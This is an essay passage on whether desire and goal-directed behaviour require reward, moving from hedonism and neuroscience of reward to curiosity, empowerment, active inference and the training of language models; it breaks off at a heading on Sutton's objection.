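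Butler's premise is that desire comes before pleasure, but a cool breeze can please someone who wasn't hoping for one. *Butler's Stone* (Tilley, 2018) therefore limits the premise to some pleasures. Even with this limit, the argument has a gap, which Sober (1992) identified. Hedonists claim that the expectation of pleasure comes before the desire. Suppose a friend recommends a novel to someone, who expects to enjoy it, wants to read it for that reason, and then enjoys it partly because they wanted to read it. The desire came before the pleasure, as Butler says, but hedonism is still true of this case.

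Tilley concludes that Butler's argument does not refute hedonism but does remove a popular reason for believing it. That reason is that getting what we want usually feels good, which suggests that the good feeling was our aim. If Butler's premise is right, we may instead feel good because we wanted something else and got it.

The hedonist's best reply to apparent counterexamples is to distinguish basic desires from other desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism defines a basic desire as a desire for something regardless of what else the person thinks it might bring about. A hedonist can then say that people do want knowledge, fame and revenge, but that only the desire for pleasure is basic. On this view, a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades must have expected a joyful afterlife, or at least a moment's satisfaction in her sacrifice.

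But a hedonist can explain anything anyone does this way. If a man goes to wrestling practice expecting to hurt his knees, the hedonist says he must have expected to enjoy it anyway. If he stays home and eats linguine, the hedonist says he expected to enjoy that more. A reward function that an observer rewrites to fit whatever a rat does has the same weakness. Hedonism is testable only if its defenders name the expected pleasure in advance, and then the soldier looks like an exception.

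Addiction might provide a clearer counterexample to hedonism. People can want something without liking it, but to refute hedonism a person would have to want something without even expecting to like it. A review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that research on addiction points to such cases. Garson (2016) is more cautious in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*. After corresponding with Kent Berridge, he found no well-documented example of someone who strongly wanted a thing while believing it would bring no pleasure at all.

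Tan's *Can machines have desires?* describes heroin users in hospital who would press a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes for a small dose of morphine, but not for salt water. In a separate study, users had rated that dose as worthless. But users gave those ratings after the dose, so the ratings do not show what people expected while they were pressing.

### Pleasure as a teacher

Pleasure could also control what people want even when they want something other than pleasure, a view Garson calls reinforcement hedonism. On this view, people can want anything for its own sake, including another person's happiness, but a desire lasts only if they enjoy satisfying it or imagining it satisfied. For example, a monk's unfulfilled desire for sex can last a lifetime because he enjoys thinking about it.

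Smithies gives pleasure a different role in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. On this view, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Helena enjoys imagining that Demetrius loves her, and is unhappy because he doesn't. She wants his love, and her pleasure in imagining it is part of wanting it rather than the thing she wants.

Garson finds support for reinforcement hedonism in the work of the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, who let a rat drink sugar water and made it ill a few hours later. The rat went after the sugar water again when it next had the chance, and stopped wanting it only when it tasted it and felt sick. Garson takes this to mean that the rat's goal was the sugar water, and that the nausea lowered the value of that goal.

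In related experiments, Dickinson and Bernard Balleine taught rats to press a lever for a food, made them ill after they ate it, and let them taste it again away from the lever. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, they pressed less than rats that had not tasted the food again. Pressing had never made them ill, so a rule that only strengthens or weakens past actions cannot explain the difference. The rats seem to have pressed to get that food, which is good evidence for the pursuit claim if "reward" means the outcome.

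Garson concedes that it does not rule out hedonism, because the rats may have wanted the food for the pleasure they expected from it. His case against traditional hedonism rests instead on an evolutionary argument by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson. Natural selection could produce parents who look after their children because they want them to do well. Or it could produce parents who want only their own pleasure, but believe that looking after their children will bring it. Both kinds of parent need beliefs and desires, so neither should be much harder to evolve or use much more energy. But the second kind will neglect their children if the belief ever fails.

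The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that evolution could have made that belief impossible to dislodge. Garson answered that the hedonistic design still has an extra part that can go wrong. This is only a weak reason to doubt hedonism, since evolution does not always produce the most reliable design and nobody has measured how often either design would fail.

### The reward theory of desire

In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) say that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that to want something is to be motivated to bring it about. Warren Quinn's counterexample is a man who turns on every radio he sees. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn radios on, but he does not seem to want them on.

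Timothy Schroeder, later with Nomy Arpaly, proposed that wanting something for its own sake is having a reward system that treats it as a reward. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) illustrates this with their example of Juan, who is learning to dance. Juan steps back as his partner approaches, and his partner smiles. If seeing the smile makes Juan's brain release a learning signal that strengthens his tendency to step back, then the smile is a reward for him. On this theory, he wants the smile or whatever it stands for, such as his partner's approval.

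The learning signal makes Juan's state a desire, but the desire is for approval rather than reward. Similarly, a thirsty person can want water without wanting the hydrogen in it. The reward theory therefore ties every desire to the reward system without implying that anyone is trying to set off the learning signal.

Schroeder supports the theory with evidence from Parkinson's disease, in which the loss of dopamine makes it hard to start voluntary movements. People with the disease can still judge that they have good reason to get up. If that judgement could move the body by itself, losing dopamine should not matter so much. Schroeder infers that action normally needs the reward system, and so needs desire. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, notes that the actions that bypass this system include habits and the tics of Tourette's syndrome. But he points out that the evidence shows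 only that a desire comes before normal action. A belief about what one ought to do may come earlier and produce the desire.

Another, simpler objection is that difficulty moving is not a lack of desire, since someone who cannot get out of a chair may badly want to. Le Heron, Morris and Manohar (2025), in *Understanding disrupted motivation in Parkinson's disease through a value-based decision-making lens*, describe loss of motivation as a problem for many people with the disease and link it to brain systems for goal-directed behaviour. This loss of motivation is more relevant to Schroeder's theory than slow movement is, as is the case of KD, who moved normally.

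Other objections concern what the theory counts as a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out that, under the theory, a creature could want sunny days even if it could not move and felt nothing when the sun came out, as long as its representations of sunshine drove the right kind of learning. Schroeder can accept this because he thinks science has to discover what desire is, as it discovered what water is. A review of his earlier book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that he conflates two meanings of "reward". In ordinary use, a reward is something a person has earned or worked for, but in psychology it is whatever reinforces behaviour, so a theory of one may not explain the other.

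The same review objects to what the theory implies about hunger. Schroeder's basic desires are stable, but appetite comes and goes, so he concludes that a hungry child ultimately wants to keep things like blood sugar at the right level and wants a bread roll only as a means to that. It is much more natural to say that the child wants the roll itself.

If any dopamine-driven learning were enough for desire, Costa's rats would have wanted the neutral sounds they learned to link, but animals will not work to hear such sounds. Schroeder therefore needs to say which learning signals count as reward.

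### Wanting as expecting

Pober keeps the link between desire and the reward system but changes which part of the system matters. In one of his examples, Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them to be polite, and loves them. In another, Homer buys a chocolate bar that he loved as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but it turns out to be too sweet. If people desire whatever their reward system treats as a reward when they get it, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the chocolate. Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that Marge really wanted anything that tastes like chicken, and did not know that frog legs do. Pober thinks it more plausible that she came to want frog legs after trying them, and that Homer did want the chocolate.

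Pober's main argument is about timing. A desire must be able to cause the action that satisfies it, but the response to a received reward comes only after the action has worked. Expected reward rises earlier, at the first sign that the reward is available. On his account, Schultz's monkeys wanted juice because their reward systems were set up to respond to signs of it.

This question matters for how we judge addiction. Pober takes the evidence to show that an addicted person's reward system keeps predicting more reward from the drug than it delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder count this as a faulty prediction, not as part of what the person wants, so they argue that it can make the person less responsible for taking the drug. If Pober is right that the expectation is the desire, their argument fails.

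Arpaly and Schroeder reject this version because predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober replies that their own theory already includes representations in desires. Homer's case supports Pober, because it seems natural to say that Homer's desire for the chocolate involved a mistake.

### Rats that could switch on the signal

Letting animals turn on the reward signal themselves is a more direct test of whether they are after it. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for a short burst of current. When the electrode was in the right place, rats pressed hundreds of times an hour. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague gave hungry rats a short daily session with two levers, one for food and one for current. Some of the rats spent so much of the session pressing for current that they would have starved if the sessions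 had continued.

Rats that press for current seem to be pursuing the signal, but the current could instead be a teaching signal that strengthens pressing until it displaces all other behaviour, even in a rat with no goal. Rats often stopped soon after the current was off, and some needed a free burst before they would start again, which would be odd if they remembered the current as something worth getting. An electrode also activates many cells besides dopamine neurons. So these experiments are good evidence that stimulation can dominate a rat's behaviour, but weak evidence that ordinary rats seek a signal in their own brains.

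### Innate signals

De Font-Reaulx compares three views of what the reward in reinforcement learning corresponds to in animals and people. The simplest view, which he calls nativism, is that reward is a set of innate signals caused by things like food, sex and bodily harm. This fits temporal-difference learning well, because that learning rule needs a stable signal with identifiable causes. On this view, money would be a secondary reinforcer.

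De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism reduces every other aim to a means. A scientist would do research, and a parent would love a child, for the sake of food, sex and comfort. The best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced the reward signal. People usually see similar behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling on a phone, as a problem, and they can sometimes resist it.

Both objections assume that people pursue the innate signals. A nativist could reply that the signals only train people to want other things for their own sake. The scientist then has no reason to press the button for the first time, although doing so might train a strong habit. This account fits the behavior of Olds and Milner's rats, but it gives up the idea that one number both trains an agent and defines what it pursues.

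Innate signals also need an origin, and one possibility is the body's need to stay within certain limits. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a model in which reward is movement towards a set point, such as the right amount of water in the body. In a simple version with two needs, an animal's drive is its distance from both set points:

D = √(f² + w²)

reward = D before − D after

Here f and w are how far the animal is below its set points for food and water, respectively. Suppose a drink reduces w by 3, while a dry meal reduces f by 3 but raises w by 2, because digesting it uses water.

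| Food shortage f | Water shortage w | Drive D | Reward for a drink | Reward for a dry meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 10 | +2.19 | −0.44 |
| 6 | 2 | 6.32 | +0.24 | +1.32 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.71 | +2.39 |

In the top row, a drink takes w from 8 to 5, so D falls from 10 to √61, or 7.81. The animal is equally short of food in all three rows, but the dry meal is a punishment when the animal is very thirsty and a large reward when it is not. Thirsty animals do eat less dry food. The model also connects learning with survival, because if γ is below 1, an agent that maximizes its discounted reward also minimizes its discounted future drive.

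The model is a more precise version of Hull's drive reduction and has some of the same problems. In Keramati and Gutkin's account, the brain estimates a food's benefit from its taste, which could explain why saccharin is rewarding. The model has more trouble explaining why Harlow's monkeys opened latches, because it is unclear which bodily set point this moved them toward. If a device made the brain's sensors register water that wasn't there, the signal would still be a reward under the model, so an agent that learned from that reward would keep using the device while it became dehydrated.

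Natural selection presumably produced the set points and tastes, but it need not have made animals care about survival or reproduction as such. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto tested different reward functions on simulated learners, and in one test the best reward function differed from fitness itself. A learner's fitness depended only on eating, but it could not eat while thirsty. Learners did better if they were also rewarded for not being thirsty, because this taught them to drink.

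*Pleasure and Desire*, an essay on the Brains Blog, makes a similar point about feelings. It argues that pleasure carries information about what is good for survival and reproduction, but doesn't represent it as good for those ends. This is why people can enjoy calorie-free drinks and sex with contraception. Evolution explains why these things are rewarding, but people who enjoy them are not usually trying to pass on their genes.

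### Acquired goals

Another view is that reward is progress towards goals, including goals that people acquire during their lives. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield argued in 2019 that animals compare their current state with a desired one and try to reduce the distance. This is like the model of hunger and thirst, except that the desired state could also be a finished proof or a happy child. The view fits the way people usually explain actions, and it explains why the same exam mark can please one student and disappoint another.

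De Font-Reaulx objects that this leads to a regress. If someone learns to care about gardening, something must have made that goal worth adopting. If that something was another acquired goal, the same question arises about it. Innate set points could stop the regress, but then the first learning would again depend on innate signals. He also doubts that calories and a mathematical proof can play the same role in the mind.

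On this view, people have no reason to stimulate their own reward signal unless doing so achieves one of their goals. That explains why a person might refuse a drug they know would feel wonderful. But it explains how pressing a lever became more important than food to a starving rat only if the signal can create goals as well as record progress towards them.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own view is that reward signals are evidence about what is worth having. It relies on what he calls basic value, a quantity that the mind estimates and tries to increase. Part of his argument is that people can change what they want without receiving a new reward signal. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. Under the ordinary temporal-difference rule, the desire would weaken only after they ate a doughnut and found it disappointing. Lauria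 and Deonna describe a related proposal by Peter Railton, in which people learn what to want by comparing how good they expected something to be with how good it was, as Homer could after eating his chocolate bar.

Simple learning rules would still work on this account, as long as the signals are right on average. Suppose an apple has a basic value of 2 and its signals vary between 1 and 3 but average 2. The learner's estimate will settle around 2. But if sugar adds 1 to every signal from a doughnut whose basic value is 1, the estimate will settle around 2 instead of 1, however many doughnuts the learner eats.

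De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that affects motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines a man called Kurt who tries to be as holy as possible, and whose behaviour we could explain even if nothing is really holy. This definition doesn't require proof that anything is objectively valuable, but it makes it hard to say when a signal is misleading. The doughnut's signal is too high only if there is a fact about how valuable the doughnut is, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether there are any such facts. Health could provide such a fact, but people often knowingly choose things that are bad for their health.

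This account gives the clearest reason not to stimulate one's own reward signal, which is that the signal would then be false evidence. Someone who knew where it came from should ignore it, as they would an optical illusion. A rat has no way of knowing where it came from. But an illusion usually looks the same after a person has learned how it works, and many people still crave a drug long after deciding it is not worth taking.

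## Can purposeful behaviour be built without a reward function?

Engineers can build agents without a reward system to see what they still pursue, an experiment nobody can run on a person. Several groups have built simulated agents that explore, find food or avoid danger without being rewarded for it. An observer could still describe any of these agents as maximising some reward, as with the thermostat. The more useful test is whether the agent itself calculates a number for each outcome and uses it to act or learn.

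### Curiosity as a reward

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for its own mistakes. The program tries to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the error:

bonus = (what it observed − what it predicted)²

If an agent that gets a bonus for prediction error predicts a brightness of 0.2 and sees 0.9, the bonus is the squared error, 0.49. As the agent learns to predict one room, the bonus there shrinks, so it does better by moving to another.

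Agents trained only on a curiosity bonus can do surprisingly well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), they learned to play many Atari games, and two such agents kept up rallies in Pong. One plausible reason is that losing returns a player to a familiar opening screen, while surviving shows it something new.

A television showing random static defeats the method. The agent can never predict the next frame, so the bonus never shrinks and the agent keeps watching. When the same researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal reliably. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in the wind, and proposes that agents predict only things they can affect or that affect them. But as *How to Stay Curious while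 Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out, this fails if the agent has a remote control, because its actions then affect the screen.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures the damage in a grid of 900 cells that each show the agent 200 pixels. In half the cells the pattern never changes, and in the other half every pixel is random. The best prediction for a random pixel is one half, which gives an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the agent trains. After 35,000 steps, an agent using Schmidhuber's first rule had learned almost nothing in the predictable cells, where its average error was still 7.11.

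Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward learning progress instead of error:

bonus = error before learning − error after learning

The agent then earns 7.07 − 7.07 = 0 for watching static, and also 0 for a pattern it already knows. It earns 2.07 for a new pattern that brings the error down from 7.07 to 5. In practice, progress is hard to measure. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) offers a way to measure it, but still describes robust exploration near such distractions as an open problem.

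A curious agent needs no points from the game, but it still has a reward signal, because it receives a bonus after it acts, and that bonus changes how it acts later. Researchers in the field accept this. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) lists both an intrinsic reward and choosing actions in relation to it among the defining ingredients of computational curiosity.

Designers can also drop the curiosity bonus and keep the outside reward. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* argues that curiosity emerges in a reward-maximising agent whenever information helps it get more reward. On this view, a kitten has to play because it can't inherit an adult cat's skills, whereas a robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network and never need to play. If this is right, an agent wouldn't need a separate drive for curiosity, but without one it would depend more on outside reward.

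### Keeping options open

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Formally, it is

E = max I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's action, S′ is the situation that follows, and I is the mutual information between them, meaning how many bits of information about the result one gains by knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a certain result, E is simply log₂ of the number of different situations the agent can reach.

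Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents should instead maximise the variety of their future actions and situations. At each step, the agent collects

H(A) + βH(S′)

where H(A) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of its own action. H(S′) is the entropy of the result once the action is known, and β sets how much that counts. Later steps count for less, through the usual discount γ.

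Suppose an agent on a three-by-three grid can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right, but cannot leave the grid. The table gives both measures in bits for a single step, with β set to 1 and each available action equally likely.

| Situation | Empowerment | Path occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| In the centre, with 5 options | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| In a corner, with 3 options | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| In the centre on ice, where every action leads to one of the 5 cells at random | 0 | 4.64 |
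| Dead, with nothing left to do | 0 | 0 |

Both measures are higher in the centre than in the corner, and higher when the agent is alive than when it is dead, although nobody has assigned points for either. They differ on the ice, where the agent has no control. Its empowerment there is zero, but path occupancy includes the randomness as extra variety. A path-occupancy agent can therefore fall into the television trap. In one test, agents with a larger β spent more time in a room that moved them about at random. Agents with a larger γ spent less time there, because they were more far-sighted and avoided places where they could not reliably get food.

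Looking ahead can make a variety-seeking agent behave as if it had a goal. When β is 0 and each action has only one possible result, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(γV), where V is the value of the situation it leads to, now measured with natural logarithms. If γ is 0.9 and one action leads to a situation worth 2 while the other leads to death, worth 0, the weights are 6.05 and 1, so the agent chooses the first action 86% of the time. If the first situation is worth 20, the odds of it choosing that action are about 66 million to one.

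Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent in four connected rooms, each with food in a corner. The agent lost a unit of energy with every step. It wandered through all four rooms when it had energy to spare and headed straight for food when it ran low. By contrast, an agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time.

In another simulation, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. The path-occupancy mouse often lured the cat round an obstacle and then ate, and it circled in either direction about equally often. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time. A four-legged robot, whose trial ended if it fell or its body rose too high, learned to walk, jump and spin. A cart with a pole hinged on top kept the pole swinging from side to side, while a cart rewarded only for survival held it nearly upright.

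Empowerment produced less varied behaviour. In the four rooms, an agent that planned five steps ahead shuttled between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, it tried to keep the pole upright, the position from which small pushes can produce the widest range of results.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say they abandon reward maximisation, but they mean external reward, and they call path occupancy an intrinsic reward. It differs from an ordinary reward because it depends on the agent's policy as well as on what happens, with the same action bringing more reward if the agent rarely takes it. An agent maximising an ordinary reward never needs to randomise, but a path-occupancy agent usually has to vary its behaviour to do well.

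Empowerment is even less like an ordinary reward, because the empowerment of a sequence of actions is not the sum of the empowerment of each step. But both kinds of agent still score their prospects and favour those with higher scores.

### Acting to make predictions come true

In active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, the agent acts to avoid surprise, which is the reverse of Schmidhuber's first idea. Surprise here means −ln P, where P is the probability that the agent's model gives to an observation. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61.

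The model represents preferences as expectations. For example, an animal's model might give a high probability to being warm. If the animal is cold, it can reduce the mismatch by moving into the sun. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), an early statement of the theory, describes this as seeking out what one expects and so avoiding surprises.

One objection to the idea that animals want to avoid surprise is that they should then find a dark, silent room and stay there. A review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* discusses a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the usual reply, that surprise depends on the animal's model. Evolution has given animals models in which hunger and thirst are improbable, so staying in a dark room would soon become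 very surprising, even if nothing in the room changed.

This answers the objection, but only by giving the agent preferences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* compares active inference with and without preferences, and finds that an agent without them only makes its model match the world. The animal leaves the dark room because its model assigns a high probability to being fed, which affects its behaviour much as a reward for being fed would.

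A small calculation shows how close the two are. To choose a plan, an active-inference agent compares Q, the outcomes it predicts, with C, the outcomes it prefers. When it can observe its situation fully, it picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

G = Σ Q ln(Q/C)

This is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose being fed has a reward R of 1 and being hungry a reward of 0, and let C be proportional to e^(kR), where k is the strength of the preference. C then gives being fed a probability of 0.9 when k = 2.2 and 0.99995 when k = 10.

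| Plan | Chance of being fed | G with k = 2.2 | G with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search at random | 30% | 1.03 | 6.39 |
| Go to the usual place | 80% | 0.04 | 1.50 |
| Open a full larder | 100% | 0.11 | 0.00 |

With the weaker preference, the agent chooses an 80% chance of food over certain food, because 80% is a closer match, as a distribution, to the preferred 90%. An agent that simply maximised this reward would choose the certain food. *Active inference* (2019) makes the general point that a reward can be read as the logarithm of a preferred probability, but that matching a distribution is different from maximising reward.

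Substituting the reward into the formula for G shows where the difference comes from:

G = −k × (expected reward) − (entropy of outcomes) + constant

Minimising G therefore maximises reward plus a bonus for varied outcomes. As k grows, the bonus matters less. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that, in the limit, every plan that minimises G also maximises expected reward, and the bonus only breaks ties. The usual method of choosing actions is guaranteed to be optimal only one step ahead, because it counts future actions that the agent would not choose. A newer version, which assumes that the agent will keep choosing well, is optimal over any finite number of steps.

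Control as inference starts from reinforcement learning and reaches nearly the same result. It adds a yes-or-no variable, "this step was optimal", to the agent's model and sets the probability of "yes" to e^r, where r is the reward. The reward is therefore the logarithm of that probability, and it must be zero or negative so that the probability is never above 1. The agent assumes that it acted optimally and infers which action it took. If two actions were equally likely beforehand and their rewards are 0 and −1, their weights are 1 and 0.37, so the agent takes the first with a probability of 73%.

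Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compare the two frameworks in the same notation. Much of the difference is in where each puts the reward. Active inference builds it into the agent's predictions, biasing them towards what the agent prefers, while control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and adds the reward separately.

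Active inference and control as inference also differ in how agents explore. In active inference, gaining information counts in an action's favour, so an agent that doesn't know which of two cups hides some food has a reason to look under one even if it can't eat the food. Control as inference encourages only random variation in the agent's actions. A reward-maximising agent that plans under uncertainty will also look under the cup, but only if looking could lead to more reward. How much the two theories differ depends on the version of active inference. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) finds that one form of it is a special case of control as inference.

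Active inference has therefore mainly changed how the agent represents reward, rather than removing it. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) even makes the opposite conversion, learning an expert's preferences and constructing a reward from them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, in a predictable world with discounting, their active-inference agent is equivalent to one that gets a reward of 1 for every step it is alive and 0 once it is dead.

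### Goals, constraints and staying alive

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes a "self-preserving agent" that uses neither a reward signal nor reward maximisation. The agent has bodily states, such as its water level, and if one of them reaches a fatal level, the agent can never leave that state. It plans by working out which goals it can reach without entering such a state.

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, develop the method further. For each situation and action, g is the probability that the agent achieves its goal at that step, and c is the probability that it breaks no constraint, such as staying out of a fire. The feasibility κ (kappa) of the goal from situation s is

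κ(s) = max c × [g + (1 − g) × average κ(s′)]

where the maximum is over the available actions and s′ is the next situation. If several actions are equally feasible, the agent takes the fastest.

Suppose a ledge leads to the goal in two steps, with a 10% risk of a fatal fall, and a safe path takes four. Feasibility is 0.9 for the ledge and 1 for the path, so the agent takes the path. An agent with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount of 0.9 would value the ledge at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the path at 0.9³, or about 0.73, so it would take the ledge. Without the discount, its values would be 0.9 and 1, the same as the feasibilities. For a single goal, then, feasibility is the expected total reward when reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The equation also has the form that Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows, with cg as the reward and c(1 − g) as a discount that varies from step to step.

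Ringstrom and Schrater's agent is new in that it keeps a separate record of where and when each plan is likely to succeed or fail. A value alone would not give this information, because 0.73 could mean a certain success on the fourth step or a 73% chance of immediate success. With the record, the agent can work out how thirsty it will be on arrival and whether it can then start another plan.

The main example is a honey badger that has to take honey and flowers to a friend beyond a mountain. It needs a key guarded by a sleeping bear, and must fetch the key before it picks up the honey and flowers, because the smell of either would wake the bear. It also has to drink from a lake on the way to stay alive. Each of its movements goes in the intended direction only 95% of the time. Its plan succeeds with a probability of 0.3, and it can identify which dangers account for the other 0.7.

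Ringstrom argues that bodily states and possessions can change in ways that a running total of reward cannot. In some video games, for instance, a player can carry at most 999 coins, while a total can rise forever. A post on the Alignment Forum, also titled *Reward is not necessary*, concludes that the paper refutes the idea that agents become expected-utility maximisers as they become more capable. The coin example is too weak to support that conclusion, because a reward that depends on how many coins the player has can be zero once the player has 999.

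A planner also needs some way to choose its goals, and Ringstrom and Schrater accept that the old question of where rewards come from now applies to goals. They propose that the agent calculate how much empowerment it would gain by the end of each plan and pick the plan with the largest expected gain. Empowerment measures, in bits, how many outcomes the agent can reliably bring about. If a key raises that number from four to eight, the agent's empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3. A plan that ends in death reduces it from 2 bits to 0.

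Maximising empowerment does reintroduce an objective, as the title of Ringstrom's later workshop paper shows, *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*. But the agent isn't given a value for a key. It calculates one from its own model of the world, and the value changes if the door turns out to be unlocked. This is an advantage over a list of points that a designer has to guess. The model doesn't make more control better than less, though. Ringstrom chose to have the agent maximise empowerment, and the same agent would plan its way to a death state if it were set to minimise empowerment instead.

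### No signal, no function, no objective

Researchers use "reward-free" for several different things. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) calls a learning signal reward-independent if it does not depend on the reward for the task that the learning later helps with. Novelty and learning progress qualify, even when engineers implement them as rewards. This definition suits research on how learning transfers between tasks, but an agent can meet it and still learn entirely from a reward signal.

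An agent can lack a reward signal, a reward function or an objective, and these are different things to lack:

| Agent | Does a reward signal train it? | Does it score situations? | What does it maximise or minimise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious game player | Yes, its own bonus | Yes | Total bonus |
| Path-occupancy agent in the four rooms | No, it plans from a known model | Yes, but the score depends on its own policy | Variety of future actions |
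| Path-occupancy robot with four legs | Yes, the variety of its actions | Yes, in the same way | Variety of future actions |
| Active-inference agent in a known world | No | Yes, through its preferences | Expected free energy |
| Self-preserving agent | No | Yes, by empowerment | Feasibility and empowerment gain |
| Random walker | No | No | Nothing |

An agent that can plan from an accurate model can easily do without a reward signal, but doing without a reward function is harder. Path occupancy comes closest, since no fixed rule determines its numbers from the situation and action alone, but the agent still has a precise objective.

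Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues included the random walker as a comparison. It had no objective, chose every move at random, and starved before exploring much of the four rooms. A thermostat has no internal objective either, but it keeps a house warm because an engineer chose the right rule beforehand. An agent can therefore behave usefully without computing an objective of its own, as long as something else, such as a designer, natural selection or earlier training, has already selected its policy.

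## Does a system trained only to predict text have any goals?

A language model gets its first policy from human writing, much as a thermostat gets its rule from an engineer. During pretraining, the model learns only to predict the next piece of text and receives no reward for winning a game or staying alive. If it can still behave purposefully, then purposeful behaviour does not always need a history of reward.

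### How pretraining works

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in a run of tokens, called a prefix, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The training program then looks up which token actually came next and calculates

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to that token)

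The loss is 0 if the model gave the text that actually came next a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its scores, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

Suppose the text is "the cat sat on the mat", the model has read as far as the second "the", and only three tokens are possible. According to *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026), the score of the actual next token, "mat", gets an upward push of 1 minus its probability, and every other score gets a downward push equal to its own probability. In the table, each score moves by half its push.

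| Next token | Probability before | Push on its score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat (the actual one) | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.32 |
| sofa | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.41 |
| roof | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.27 |

The loss falls from 1.61 to 1.15. (Real training changes the weights rather than the scores, takes much smaller steps and averages over many prefixes at once.)

Over many texts, a model's average loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match how often each token follows a given prefix. If "mat" follows a prefix 60% of the time and "sofa" 40%, a model that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, while one that predicts 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.85. By contrast, a learner that earned 1 point for each correct guess would always guess "mat", because that would be right 60% of the time, while guessing in proportion would be right only 52% of the time.

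### Is the loss a reward?

The loss resembles a reward signal, since it is a number computed after a prediction that changes later predictions. But unlike an agent's actions, the model's predictions in pretraining can't affect what comes next. If a person wrote "the cat sat on the mat", the next prefix contains "mat" whatever the model predicted. So the model can't explore by trying "sofa" to see how the story would have gone.

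The loss also does not make one event better than another for the model. A story where the hero drowns gives the same loss as one where the hero survives, if both are equally predictable. Pretraining is closer to what happened in the visual cortex of the mice that ran through picture corridors without a water reward.

The difference between learning to predict text and learning from reward looks smaller in the mathematics. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, makes an action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that training a model on human-written answers makes the same kind of update, with the human's token as the action and a fixed credit of 1 in place of the reward. This training comes after pretraining, but *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that it uses the same loss.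 So we can describe pretraining as reinforcement learning in which every human-written token earns a reward of 1.

This description is correct, but the reward of 1 carries no information. Everything the model learns comes from which text people wrote. If the model wrote the text itself and earned 1 for every token, the pushes would cancel on average, as they did for the mouse that got water whether or not it licked.

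The model's own guesses can produce the same average update, but only with an odd reward that shrinks as the model improves. In the example, the model would guess "mat" 20% of the time, so the reward would have to be 1/0.2, or 5, for each correct guess and 0 for each wrong one. Once the probability of "mat" reached 0.9, the reward for a correct guess would be only 1.11. *GFT* (2026) derives this kind of equivalence, treating training on human answers as reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. The prefixes would still come from human text, so a guess could never have later consequences, as if the discount factor γ were 0.

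Whether to call the loss a reward is partly a choice of words. Either way, pretraining never makes a token more likely because of the effects that token had.

### Sutton's objection

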